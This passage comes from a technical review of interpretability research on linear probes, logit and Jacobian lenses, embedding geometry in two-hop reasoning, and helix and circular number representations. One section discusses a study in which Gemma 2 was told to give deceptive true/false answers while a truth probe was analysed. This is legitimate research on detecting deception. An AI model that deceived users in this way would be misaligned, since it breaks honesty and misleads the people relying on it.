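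Pimentel and colleagues object that the best solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity favours probes that memorise badly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probing method that had looked highly selective in the paper's other experiments got 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method. The paper questions the assumption that random labels can't be encoded in the activations. This criticism seems fair, since activations that encode a word's identity also encode any tag that depends only on the word.

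For two-hop tasks, researchers can prevent this kind of memorisation by testing a probe on books it didn't see in training. But testing on new inputs doesn't help with x + 10, because the probe works perfectly on new numbers. A probe for random labels would fail on them, so the x + 10 probe would have very high selectivity. A more useful control would be a value the task doesn't need, such as x + 37. If a probe reads x + 37 just as well, reading x + 10 isn't evidence of an intermediate step.

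*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tailors its controls to the problem in this way. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes still outscore this control by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 (8B) and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 (7B), on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

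### Removing what the probe finds

None of these controls tests whether the model uses the value. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) give evidence that a model can encode a property it doesn't need. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data arranged so that certain grammatical properties, such as tense, didn't help with the task. Probes could still read these properties from the trained models, largely because the pretrained word embeddings already encoded them. In artificial tasks, models encoded a property well above chance even when it was only random noise in the data.

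Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues responded in 2021 with amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues give the formula for a property that a probe reads along a single direction w:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

If w = (2, 1) and h = (1, 3), then $h^\top w$ and $\lVert w \rVert^2$ are both 5, so the formula subtracts (2, 1) and leaves (−1, 2). The probe's reading of the new vector is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, as it would be for any starting vector. One projection is often not enough, since a new probe may find the same property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a probe, removed its direction, and repeated the process. They found that how well a probe can read a property need not correlate with how much the property matters to the model's task.

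The method's results are hard to interpret whether or not the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues point out that if behaviour doesn't change, the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer by another pathway. If behaviour does change, the projection may have removed something else. In the x + 10 example, the probe for x + 10 has the same weights as the probe for x, so removing its direction also removes x. The model would then fail at the task, and a researcher might conclude that it uses x + 10 when it needs only x.

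### Tests on recent models

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show how a probe with perfect accuracy can mislead. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one each meant to test deduction, induction and abduction (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40 in Qwen3-14B, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But labeling the questions by reasoning type groups them exactly as labeling them by benchmark does, and a probe trained to identify the benchmark was also 100% accurate.

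Sahoo and colleagues then used a linear model to predict the activations from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. They subtracted the predictions and trained a new probe on the remainder, which was about 33.5% accurate, where chance is 33.3%. They conclude that the format of the questions explains the separation entirely, which is too strong. Since the benchmark determines the type of reasoning, subtracting the average effect of the benchmark also subtracts the average effect of the reasoning type. The probe would have dropped to about chance even if the model represented deduction perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed genuine signal, and they leave a milder test, which removes only the effects of the number of options and the length, to future work.

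They also tried to steer the model from one type of reasoning towards another by adding a vector that points from the average activation for the first type to the average for the second. On questions the model had got wrong, this gave the right answer 40.0% of the time, compared with an average of 31.7% for random vectors of the same length. Five of the 20 random vectors did at least as well as the real one (p = 0.286). However, the test used at most 15 questions, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

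The study shows that 100% accuracy is no evidence of separate representations of the three types when the labels match the source of the data, but it doesn't rule out that Qwen3-14B has such representations.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, start with a probe that reads something the model uses. They told Gemma 2 (9B) to give deceptive answers about whether factual statements were true. A truth probe from Bürger and colleagues (2024) separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly at layer 20. Removing the probe's direction changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements.

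They then asked which components of the activations produce this effect. For this they used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that approximates each activation as a sum of features, only some of which are active at a time. If feature i has direction $d_i$ and strength $f_i$, then the probe's output is approximately

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i \,(w^\top d_i).$$

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking used the size of $w^\top d_i$, which measures how closely a feature lines up with the probe. The other used gradients to estimate how much a small change in the feature's strength would shift the model between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would give fewer than one. They then removed several sets of features and counted how often the answer changed:

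| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| 16 features that rank high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The features most closely aligned with the probe had only about a third of the effect of the whole direction, even though removing them changed the activations more than removing the features high on both lists did. So one can't tell from a probe's weights what a model uses.

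The title suggests a wider gap between probes and behaviour than the results support. The features in the second row also come from the probe, but they were chosen with their strength $f_i$ taken into account, and they have nearly the full effect. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a strength of 0.01 adds 0.009 to the probe's output, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and a strength of 5 adds 1. Ranking by alignment alone puts the first feature ahead, even though it adds almost nothing to the output. The gradient ranking did no better by itself, so it isn't a reliable guide to what the model uses either.

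Tiwari and colleagues also take the direction of the changes as evidence of causal control. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features high on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so the removal changed 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, a much smaller difference than 86 to 4. Tiwari and colleagues note that most of their evidence comes from one model, layer, autoencoder and task.

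Readability and use can also change differently during training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, tracked twelve lexical, grammatical and semantic properties at 19 points in the training of two Pythia models. At each point, they measured a linear probe's score at reading each property, minus its score on a control task, and the sensitivity of the model's next-token loss to changes along the probe's directions. The probes usually improved steadily and then levelled off. For several properties, the sensitivity rose early and then fell while the probe's score stayed high.

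This evidence is indirect, because a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. It also only partly supports the sceptics. After the first few dozen training steps, about 90% of the measurements in the larger model showed more sensitivity along the probe's directions than the control did. So the directions that probes find tend to affect the model's predictions, but the probe's score is a poor measure of how much.

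### Readings without training

Much of this criticism doesn't apply to the logit lens, because the lens uses no training or labels. In particular, it can't learn to add 10. If the prompt contains 699, the lens shows 709 only if it ranks "709" above almost every other token in the vocabulary, and a linear encoding of 699 doesn't favour "709" over "736" just because the task involves adding 10. A clear reading of an intermediate value from the lens is therefore stronger evidence than an equally clear one from a trained probe.

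One form of the problem may remain for numbers. If nearby numbers have similar unembeddings, activations that encode 699 might raise the score of "709" because the two numbers are close. A researcher could check this by comparing the score of "709" with the scores of "708" and "710". If the model has computed the sum, "709" should score noticeably higher than its neighbours.

The objection that a model may not use a readable value applies to the lens as much as to any probe. In the grokking experiments by Wang, Yue and colleagues, the intermediate entity was readable even in models that mostly reached the answer without it.

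A newer method goes some way towards closing this gap. Barez and colleagues describe the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. It measures how small changes to the activations at a given layer affect the final state of the residual stream, and averages this over many prompts and positions. The result is a matrix $J_\ell$, which the lens applies to the activation before the unembedding:

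$$\text{scores} = W_U \,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

The Jacobian lens needs no labels, and it accounts for what the later layers do. According to Barez and colleagues, it has been useful for studying tasks that require several steps of reasoning. But a high score for "John" means that activations like this one tend to make the model say "John" later. It doesn't show that the model used John Boyne to find the year for a particular book.

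## The view that embedding geometry determines the route

Probes and lenses examine a model's middle layers. Khandelwal and Pavlick also asked whether the vectors for a task's inputs and answers, at the two ends of the model, could predict the route. Suppose adding the same vector b to any film title's vector gives the vector for the birth year of the film's director. The layers in between then only need to add b, and the model never has to identify the director. If no such simple relation links titles to years, the model has to break the task into steps it can do. On this view, the model takes the direct route when its embedding spaces already encode the whole task, and composes otherwise.

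This view would explain why the antonym is readable when a model finds a word's antonym and translates it into Spanish, while the director of *Cape Fear* is not. It builds on more than a decade of work on how vectors encode relations.

### Offsets between word vectors

Word2Vec, which Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, is a small neural network that learns one vector for each word. Relations between words often appear in these vectors as fixed offsets. If the vectors had only two numbers, with France at (2, 1) and Paris at (3, 4), the offset from country to capital would be (1, 3). With Spain at (4, 1), adding the offset would give (5, 4), and the nearest word should be Madrid. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Word2Vec also captures word forms this way. The offset from "walk" to "walker" leads from "swim" to "swimmer", although "-er" never occurs as a separate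 word.

Offsets work for some relations and fail for others, and researchers argued for years about why. Gladkova and colleagues found in 2016 that offsets tend to fail when a relation isn't one-to-one, as with countries and their official languages. For the same reason, no single translation can map all of Boyne's books exactly to the one answer they share.

A further difficulty is that language models' vectors encode much more than meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) gives the example of "boat", which is a vehicle that floats but also a lowercase English noun that starts with "b" and rhymes with "coat". The paper argues that word arithmetic works only within the part of the activations that holds meaning. A translation between whole vectors could therefore fit badly even if the meanings line up well.

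### Adding a vector inside a language model

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for the same kind of arithmetic inside transformers. They gave the 24-layer GPT2-Medium one example of a country and its capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. In the logit lens, "Poland" is the top token from layer 15 to layer 18, and "Warsaw" replaces it at layer 19. The MLP at layer 19 makes the switch by adding a vector to the residual stream.

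Merullo and colleagues recorded that vector and inserted it into prompts that had nothing to do with capitals. One such prompt repeats the words "table mug free China" and stops just before "China", which the model would normally produce next. When they replaced the MLP outputs in the last six layers with the vector from the Polish example, the top token became "Beijing".

The method was less reliable across the full set of countries. The right capital became the top token 21.3% of the time, and its average rank rose from about 10th to about 3rd. For roughly 37% of countries, the vector had no real effect. A vector for capitalising words succeeded 53.5% of the time, and one for the past tense 7.8%. Subtracting the capitalising vector shifted the model's predictions toward lowercase words, as expected if the vector acts as an offset. In GPT-J, a larger model, the capitalising vector again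 worked well, but the other two had only weak effects.

Merullo and colleagues tried six further tasks. In the three that weren't one-to-one, such as giving a person's nationality, the input never became prominent in the middle layers, so there was no pattern like "Poland" followed by "Warsaw". They conclude that models use this mechanism only for one-to-one relations.

These experiments are good evidence that a model can apply a relation by adding a fixed vector, since they change the model's output instead of only decoding its activations. But each task has a single hop, and the model adds the vector late, to a residual stream that already represents "Poland" as a possible output. The vector connects two output words, whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick's view requires an offset from the input embeddings to the answer.

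### One matrix in place of many layers

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked how much of a model's computation a single matrix can reproduce. They took the activation s at the last token of a name, such as Miles Davis, in a middle layer. They also took the final activation, from which the model outputs "trumpet" after "Miles Davis plays the". Many nonlinear layers lie between the two, and Hernandez and colleagues treat all of them as one function F. They approximate it by its slope:

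$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the activation for some example subject and W is the matrix of F's derivatives at that point.

A slope approximates a curved function well only near the point where it is taken. For F(s) = s², the slope at 3 is 6, so the approximation is 9 + 6(s − 3). At 3.1 it gives 9.6, close to the true 9.61, but at 5 it gives 21 instead of 25. If a matrix estimated from eight musicians gives the right instrument for hundreds of others, F must be close to linear for that relation. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W over eight examples. They also multiplied it by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J, because the slopes consistently underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another.

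They tested 47 relations and counted how often the approximation gave the same answer as GPT-J itself. They included only facts that the model got right. The ranges below come from different wordings of the prompt:

| Relation | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|
| Adjective to superlative | 92–93% |
| Country to capital | 84–87% |
| Person to sport | 78–81% |
| Person to occupation | 41–46% |
| Company to chief executive | at most 6% |

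Agreement exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. GPT-J could name the heads of 69 companies, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the failure on chief executives. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations with the lowest agreement tend to have people or companies as answers, and suggest that the model may have too many possible names to encode linearly at one layer.

They then used the matrix in reverse to work out how to change the activation for Miles Davis so that the model would say "guitar". Such edits succeeded 81% of the time, averaged over the relations. So the matrices capture something the model uses, at least for the relations they fit well.

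Two of their comparisons weigh against the embedding view. When they replaced the matrix with a translation, s + b, the result agreed with the model much less often. Agreement was also much lower when they kept the matrix but applied it to the subject's embedding instead of its middle-layer activation. The near-linear relation seems to arise only after the early layers have added facts about the subject to the residual stream.

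A matrix that maps middle-layer activations to answers also can't distinguish the two routes. By the middle layers, the activation for *Cape Fear* may already encode Martin Scorsese, and the matrix would then describe only the second hop, from Scorsese to his birth year, 1942. Khandelwal and Pavlick avoid this problem by starting from the embeddings, but these lack whatever the early layers add.

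*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the case that the early layers do much of the computation. The researchers tried to predict how well Hernandez and colleagues' method would do on a relation without using the relation. They built a variant of the Jacobian lens from entities of one type, such as countries, in the neutral prompt "{} is known for". For each subject, they checked how highly this lens ranked the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. Across 28 relations in OLMo 3 (7B), higher rankings correlated with better linear approximations (rank correlation 0.74). They conclude that linearity depends largely on what the subject's activation already carries, and less on the relation.

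A linear approximation can do well simply because the answers hardly vary, which may explain the exceptions. The approximation predicts the gender that goes with a first name much better than expected from the lens, although no name is "known for" its gender. Rohweder and colleagues point out that there are only two answers to choose between. The approximation also does unexpectedly well at predicting which university a person attended, but the model's first token is "University" for 54 of the 91 people.

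### Khandelwal and Pavlick's test

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether the geometry of a whole two-hop task predicts its route. With x as the average embedding of the input's tokens and y as the unembedding of the answer's first token, they fit a translation to 100 examples of each task. They don't print a formula, but the least-squares solution is the average difference between answer and input:

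$$b = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} (y_i - x_i).$$

For every remaining example, they add the translation to x and compute the cosine similarity between the result and y. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They then average the similarities for each task and compare each average with that task's average logit lens score, which measures how clearly an intermediate value appears.

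Tasks where the translation fits better tend to have weaker intermediate values. In Llama 3 (3B), r² is 0.65 across the twelve tasks, so the fit accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the score. In the other four models, r² is between 0.61 and 0.75. The fit is an impressive predictor of whether the logit lens will find an intermediate value, because it requires only vectors from the two ends of the model.

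Khandelwal and Pavlick have changed their claim since first publishing it. In October 2025, they fitted a linear map and wrote that the geometry "mediated" the choice of mechanism. In the May 2026 version, they credit translations, which track the route better on average, and write that the geometry predicts the route.

Replacing the linear map with a translation makes the claim about embeddings more demanding, because translations are much more rigid than matrices. It is also right to replace "mediated", which implies that a model with different embeddings would have taken a different route. The experiment didn't change any embeddings, so it can only support the weaker claim that geometry predicts the route.

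### What the correlation leaves unproved

It is unclear how the embeddings could encode a task like film to birth year. The vector for *Cape Fear* is an average of the embeddings for its tokens, roughly "Cape" and "Fear". Neither word has much to do with 1942, and the model presumably has to look the fact up in its later layers. If the translation still fits this task well, as the overall trend suggests, the way the test works may explain why.

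Substituting the formula for b into the prediction for a new title x gives

$$x + b = \bar{y} + (x - \bar{x}),$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the averages over the 100 examples. The prediction is the average answer plus the title's departure from the average title. When the departure is small, every title gets nearly the same prediction, and this can still score well if the answers resemble one another. Suppose the only two answers are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their average, (10, 0), has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with both, although it contains no information about which is right.

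The answers to the book and film tasks are all years, and the first tokens of years may well have similar unembeddings, while Spanish words are more varied. Averaging over tokens also helps long inputs, because it cancels out much of what makes a title distinctive. A title of seven tokens with unrelated embeddings will typically be about 2.6 times closer to the average than a single token is. Hernandez and colleagues found that a constant prediction can be useful even on a stricter measure. When they multiplied W by zero, giving every subject of a relation the same output, the approximation still agreed with the model 17% of the time on average.

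Khandelwal and Pavlick also fitted translations to the separate hops and compared them using the same score. The fit for the first hop, such as film to director, predicts almost nothing (r² = 0.02), while the fit for the second, such as director to birth year, predicts the route nearly as well as the fit for the whole task (r² = 0.51). The second hop shares its answers with the whole task but not its inputs, so this pattern would be expected if the answers account for much of the result, though the geometry of the second hop may matter in its own right. A useful control would be to score the average answer without the title and see whether it predicts the route just as well.

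Twelve tasks is also a small sample. If the tasks were independent, a 95% confidence interval for an r² of 0.65 would run from about 0.2 to 0.9. But they aren't independent, because three translate antonyms, three double a number, and the other six form three pairs that end in birth years, capitals or facts about companies. The correlation may largely reflect differences between these five families of tasks, which differ in many ways besides geometry. In the birth-year tasks, for instance, the intermediate value is a person's name, which usually spans several tokens. The logit lens might decode such names poorly, which would lower the score even if the model had identified the person.

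Comparing examples within a task would remove many of these differences. Khandelwal and Pavlick average both quantities over each task before correlating them, so we can't tell from their result whether the individual examples that fit the translation best are the ones the model solves directly. The task of adding 100 and doubling would suit this comparison because its scores vary widely. If well-fitting numbers showed weaker intermediate values there too, neither the type of answer nor the length of the input could easily explain the pattern.

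Even then, a good fit wouldn't show that the model adds b. Merullo and colleagues found that their additive mechanism was limited to one-to-one relations, and the relation between film and birth year isn't one-to-one. The model might store separate associations between titles and years, which would also be a direct route but wouldn't involve a translation.

### Primitives and training frequency

Khandelwal and Pavlick offer a hypothesis about why geometry and route should be related. Theories of compositional thought usually assume primitives, basic elements that a mind combines but doesn't build from anything simpler. Where these primitives come from is an old problem. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model's primitives are whatever its training has led it to represent well, and that the model composes only what it doesn't represent well enough. Mapping a film to a birth year could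 then be a primitive for a model, even though a person would see two steps in it. They call the hypothesis attractive and leave it to future work.

The best evidence for the part about training comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They applied Hernandez and colleagues' method to 25 factual relations in GPT-J and two OLMo models, whose training data are public. For the OLMo models, they counted how often the two halves of each fact, such as France and Paris, occurred in the same training sequence across about two trillion tokens. They measured linearity by how often an edit based on the matrix changed the model's answer as intended.

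The more often a relation's subjects and answers occur together, the more linear the relation tends to be (r = 0.82). The frequency of the subjects alone (r = 0.66) or the answers alone (r = 0.59) predicts linearity less well. Edits nearly always worked once a relation's average co-occurrence count passed about 1,000 for OLMo (7B), 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo (1B), although some relations became linear at lower counts. Merullo and colleagues tested the OLMo models at eight points in training, from 41 billion tokens to two trillion, and found that the count mattered, not how far training had progressed.

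This fits the primitives hypothesis well, since it suggests that when two things often appear together in training data, a model comes to represent the relation between them in a simple form. Khandelwal and Pavlick cited the study for this reason in October 2025 but dropped the citation in the later version. The link to their own result is loose, because the 25 relations involve single hops and matrices that start from the middle layers, while the translation test involves two hops and starts from the embeddings.

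The two measures also relate differently to accuracy. Merullo and colleagues found that models recall the facts of a relation more accurately when the relation is more linear. But in the four additional models that Khandelwal and Pavlick tested, how well a translation fits a task accounts for only 5% to 20% of the variation in accuracy. This suggests that the cosine similarity measures something other than how well a model has learned the task.

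A natural next step would be to measure how often the inputs and answers of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks occur together in training data, which they don't report. A more decisive test would control that frequency. The grokking experiments by Wang, Yue and colleagues varied how many different two-hop facts a model saw, whereas the primitives hypothesis concerns how often it sees the same fact. One could train models on an invented world in which some titles appear with their years thousands of times and others only a few times, while every title appears equally often with its author. If the hypothesis is right, the frequent pairs should come to fit a simple geometric relation, and the model should stop using the author to get from those titles to their years.

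## The view that the structure behind a computation is often not linear

In a translation, adding 10 is the same straight step every time. On a clock, addition moves around a circle, so five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. There is good evidence that language models add numbers in something like the way a clock does. If so, a linear tool may miss a value that a model computes with, or find the value but give the wrong idea of how the model uses it.

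### Adding numbers by adding angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia (6.9B) and Llama 3.1 (8B) add two numbers between 0 and 99. In GPT-J's activations after the first layer, they found a direction along which these numbers lie roughly in order, as well as patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They describe the whole as a generalised helix, which combines a line with several circles:

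$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]^\top$$

Here $h_a$ is the activation for the number a, and the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix that maps the line and the circles into activation space.

With numbers in this form, a model can add by adding angles. Take 37 + 48:

| Period | Angle per unit | 37 | 48 | Sum of the angles | The answer |
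|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | 180° | is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 144° | 216° | 0° | is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 252° | 288° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 133.2° | 172.8° | 306° | is 85 |

The largest circle gives the full answer, but an error of 4° there turns 85 into 84 or 86. Neighbouring digits are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, so that circle can correct small errors. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) credit this explanation to Zhou and colleagues, who found in 2024 that such periodic components, or Fourier features, were critical for addition in a fine-tuned GPT-2. Feucht and colleagues also tested the explanation in Llama 3.1 (8B). When they switched off two neurons that track whether a sum is odd or even, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers next to it.

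A linear probe for the number itself would work well on a helix, because the helix includes a line. It would read 37 from the activations and suggest that the model has a number line, but it would miss the circles. If the model had only the circle with period 10, a linear probe that predicts the last digit as a number would do badly, since 9 sits next to 0. The best linear fit explains 63% of the variation and gives 3.5 for both 0 and 4. But a linear probe for the sine and cosine of the angle would be exact. The circle lies in a plane, so a linear probe can find it if the researcher chooses the right quantities to predict.

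Adding the angles is harder. The formula for the cosine of a sum is

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

which multiplies coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, and no matrix can do that. Simply adding the two vectors, as the residual stream does, gives a vector halfway between them. On the circle with period 10, 252° and 288° would give 270°, the position of 7.5. So the model needs its nonlinear parts. Kantamneni and Tegmark find that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J build the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b, and that later MLPs turn it into the answer. They suspect that the model uses a formula like the one above, but they couldn't isolate this step.

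To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran it on a problem with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with an approximation of the one for a, and measured how much the score of a + b rose:

| What they inserted | Rise at the best layer |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which activations vary most | 6.13 |
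| A polynomial in a with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix retains 86% of the effect of the real activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the real helix's success. The line, which a probe for the number would find first, adds little to the circles. The helix did worse than the nine directions on some other tasks. When the model had to multiply by 1.5, for example, the helix scored 5.16 and the nine directions scored 6.65, so the activations probably encode more about numbers than the helix captures.

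Nikankin and colleagues instead claim that models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in individual neurons rather than a general algorithm. Levy and Geva proposed in 2024 that models store numbers digit by digit, on circles in base 10. This matches the helix for the last digit but not for the others. A code for the tens digit would put 30 and 39 at the same point, while the helix's circle with period 100 places them 32° apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark consider the causal evidence for the digit circles limited.

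A model that represents the inputs on circles also may not represent their sum on one. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that probes could read the last digits of two numbers from the activations of a small Llama model fine-tuned on arithmetic, but could barely read the last digit of their sum. Even with better representations, accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than the model had trained on.

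### Whose shape is it?

A researcher looking for one value can also find a circle that represents another. In 23 × 17 = 391, the product of the last digits is 21, which determines both the final digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2. If the model arranges these products in some shape, the final digits and the carries may appear to have a shape too.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested for this in the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark used. For each quantity in two-digit addition and multiplication, they asked whether it was readable, what shape its values formed, whether the shape survived when they removed related quantities from the activations, and whether the answer depended on it. The quantity was readable in about 89% of cases, each a combination of model, layer, task and quantity. They could test whether the shape survived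 in 1,330 cases, counting variants with different preprocessing. They classed 81% of the shapes as inherited from related quantities, and only 46 cases passed all four tests.

The low number calls for caution because the final digit depends only on the product of the last digits. The test was therefore bound to class the final digit's shape as inherited, as Kumar and colleagues expected. Inherited shapes also affected the answer about as often as the others did (42% against 41%). A shape that belongs to the product of the last digits can still be part of how the model gets the final digit. The test does show that one can conclude little from reading a carry with a probe, since the model may have no separate representation of the carry.

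Kumar and colleagues also compared several shapes and found that a ribbon, a helix whose radius changes with the number, usually fit best. But the only other helix they tested had a single circle, so the result doesn't show that a ribbon fits better than Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, which has four circles.

### Days, months and the number 14

GPT-2 and Mistral 7B also represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues found these circles by searching both models for features that need more than one dimension (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). A single direction can't represent such a circle. For example, if Monday is at 0°, Tuesday and Sunday are about 51° away on opposite sides, so they have the same horizontal coordinate. Engels and colleagues also report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 (8B) use the circles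 to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 (8B) computes the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 into February. This differs from the expected method, which is to rotate around a circle with twelve positions. August is at 240° and six months are 180°, so the sum is one full turn plus 60°, which is February.

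They trained linear subspaces of a few dimensions so that swapping their contents between two prompts would change the answer predictably. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, swaps of the month or of the number of months to add worked more than 95% of the time. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swaps of the result began to work. A circle of months for the result appears at that token only in layers 22 to 25, too late to be used in the addition.

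The best evidence that the model computes 14 comes from moving activations between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues took the result from "six months after August" and inserted it into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14. Across such tests, it gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time (counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114), and it never gave a month. Questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is September. The method also worked on questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October. In 63% of those tests it output the correct sum, 30 in this example, so it had often added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

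Feucht and colleagues also found 28 neurons in layer 18 that do most of the adding there. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. Linear probes for sines and cosines, trained on ordinary sums, could steer the model's answers about months, days and hours. The steering had to be ten times as strong as the natural signal, which suggests that the later layers also rely on something else.

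The two studies may not conflict as much as they seem to. The rest of the model gets the month in the question from the circle at the word "August", so changing that circle should change the answer whether the model then rotates the circle or adds 6 and 8. But Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, and they don't know how it gets from 14 to February.

Among two-hop tasks, this is an unusually clear case of the compositional route, and linear probes can read the intermediate value. But that value is a number that the question doesn't mention and that people may not think of when they count months. A researcher who looked only for a circle of months in layer 18 would find no intermediate step.

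### The wrong variable and the wrong kind of code

The best-known example of a failed linear probe comes from the board game Othello. In 2023, Li and colleagues studied a small GPT model trained on the moves of Othello games. Nonlinear probes could read the state of the board from its activations much better than linear ones, so the model seemed to represent the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues then labeled each piece by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. With these labels, linear probes worked, and adding vectors along the probes' directions changed the model's moves as expected.

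A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a piece is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the piece, with 1 for black, is

$$c = m \times t.$$

Black pieces then have (m, t) equal to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white pieces have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Each colour occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates black from white. A linear probe for colour would fail even if the model encoded m and t perfectly linearly, whereas a nonlinear probe could learn to multiply them. The linear probe's failure shows that colour isn't linearly readable, but not that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

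New labels don't help in every case. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and keep everything in a single vector, to repeat sequences of symbols. As Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) summarise the result in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, each symbol has its own direction, and its position in the sequence determines the order of magnitude of its contribution to the vector. Suppose the first position has size 1, the second 0.1 and the third 0.01. The sequence ABA is then stored as 1.01 in the direction of A and 0.1 in the direction of B. To read the second symbol, one first has to remove the contribution of the first.

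No linear probe can tell whether the second symbol is A. If A and B are the only symbols, the second one is A when the number in A's direction is 0.1 or 0.11, isn't A when it is 1 or 1.01, and is A again at 1.1 or 1.11, so no single threshold works. The number for B adds no information because the two numbers always sum to 1.11. Csordás and colleagues found support for this encoding with interventions that used a position's scale to replace the symbol there. These worked in the smallest networks, which used only this encoding, while larger networks had linear representations. So a network can compute with values that linear tools can't isolate, but it may do so mainly when its capacity is limited.

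### Has anyone found such a code in a large language model?

In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody knew of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. A causal variable here is a value that affects the output as an algorithm predicts. They call its representation linear if a linear change of coordinates, such as a rotation, is enough to give the variable a set of coordinates of its own. By this standard the circles count as linear, because each one has its own plane. Onion representations don't, because the same line holds the symbols at several positions. (Some limit of this kind is necessary, since with unrestricted nonlinear maps one can fit almost any algorithm to a network.)

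Three studies from 2026 are possible counterexamples. All three have authors at the interpretability company Goodfire, including Geiger. The study of months by Feucht and colleagues fits the statement, because all its swaps are in linear subspaces.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama 3.1 (8B). When they moved activations from one typical value to the next, the model's answers changed smoothly. They call these curves manifolds, though they admit the term is partly aspirational. They argue that the curves challenge the idea that each concept has one direction, and show that sparse autoencoders tend to split a single curve into many features. In their mathematical model, however, every curve lies inside a linear subspace of a few dimensions. The curves are therefore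 a problem for tools that look for single directions, but they do not contradict the statement by Geiger and colleagues.

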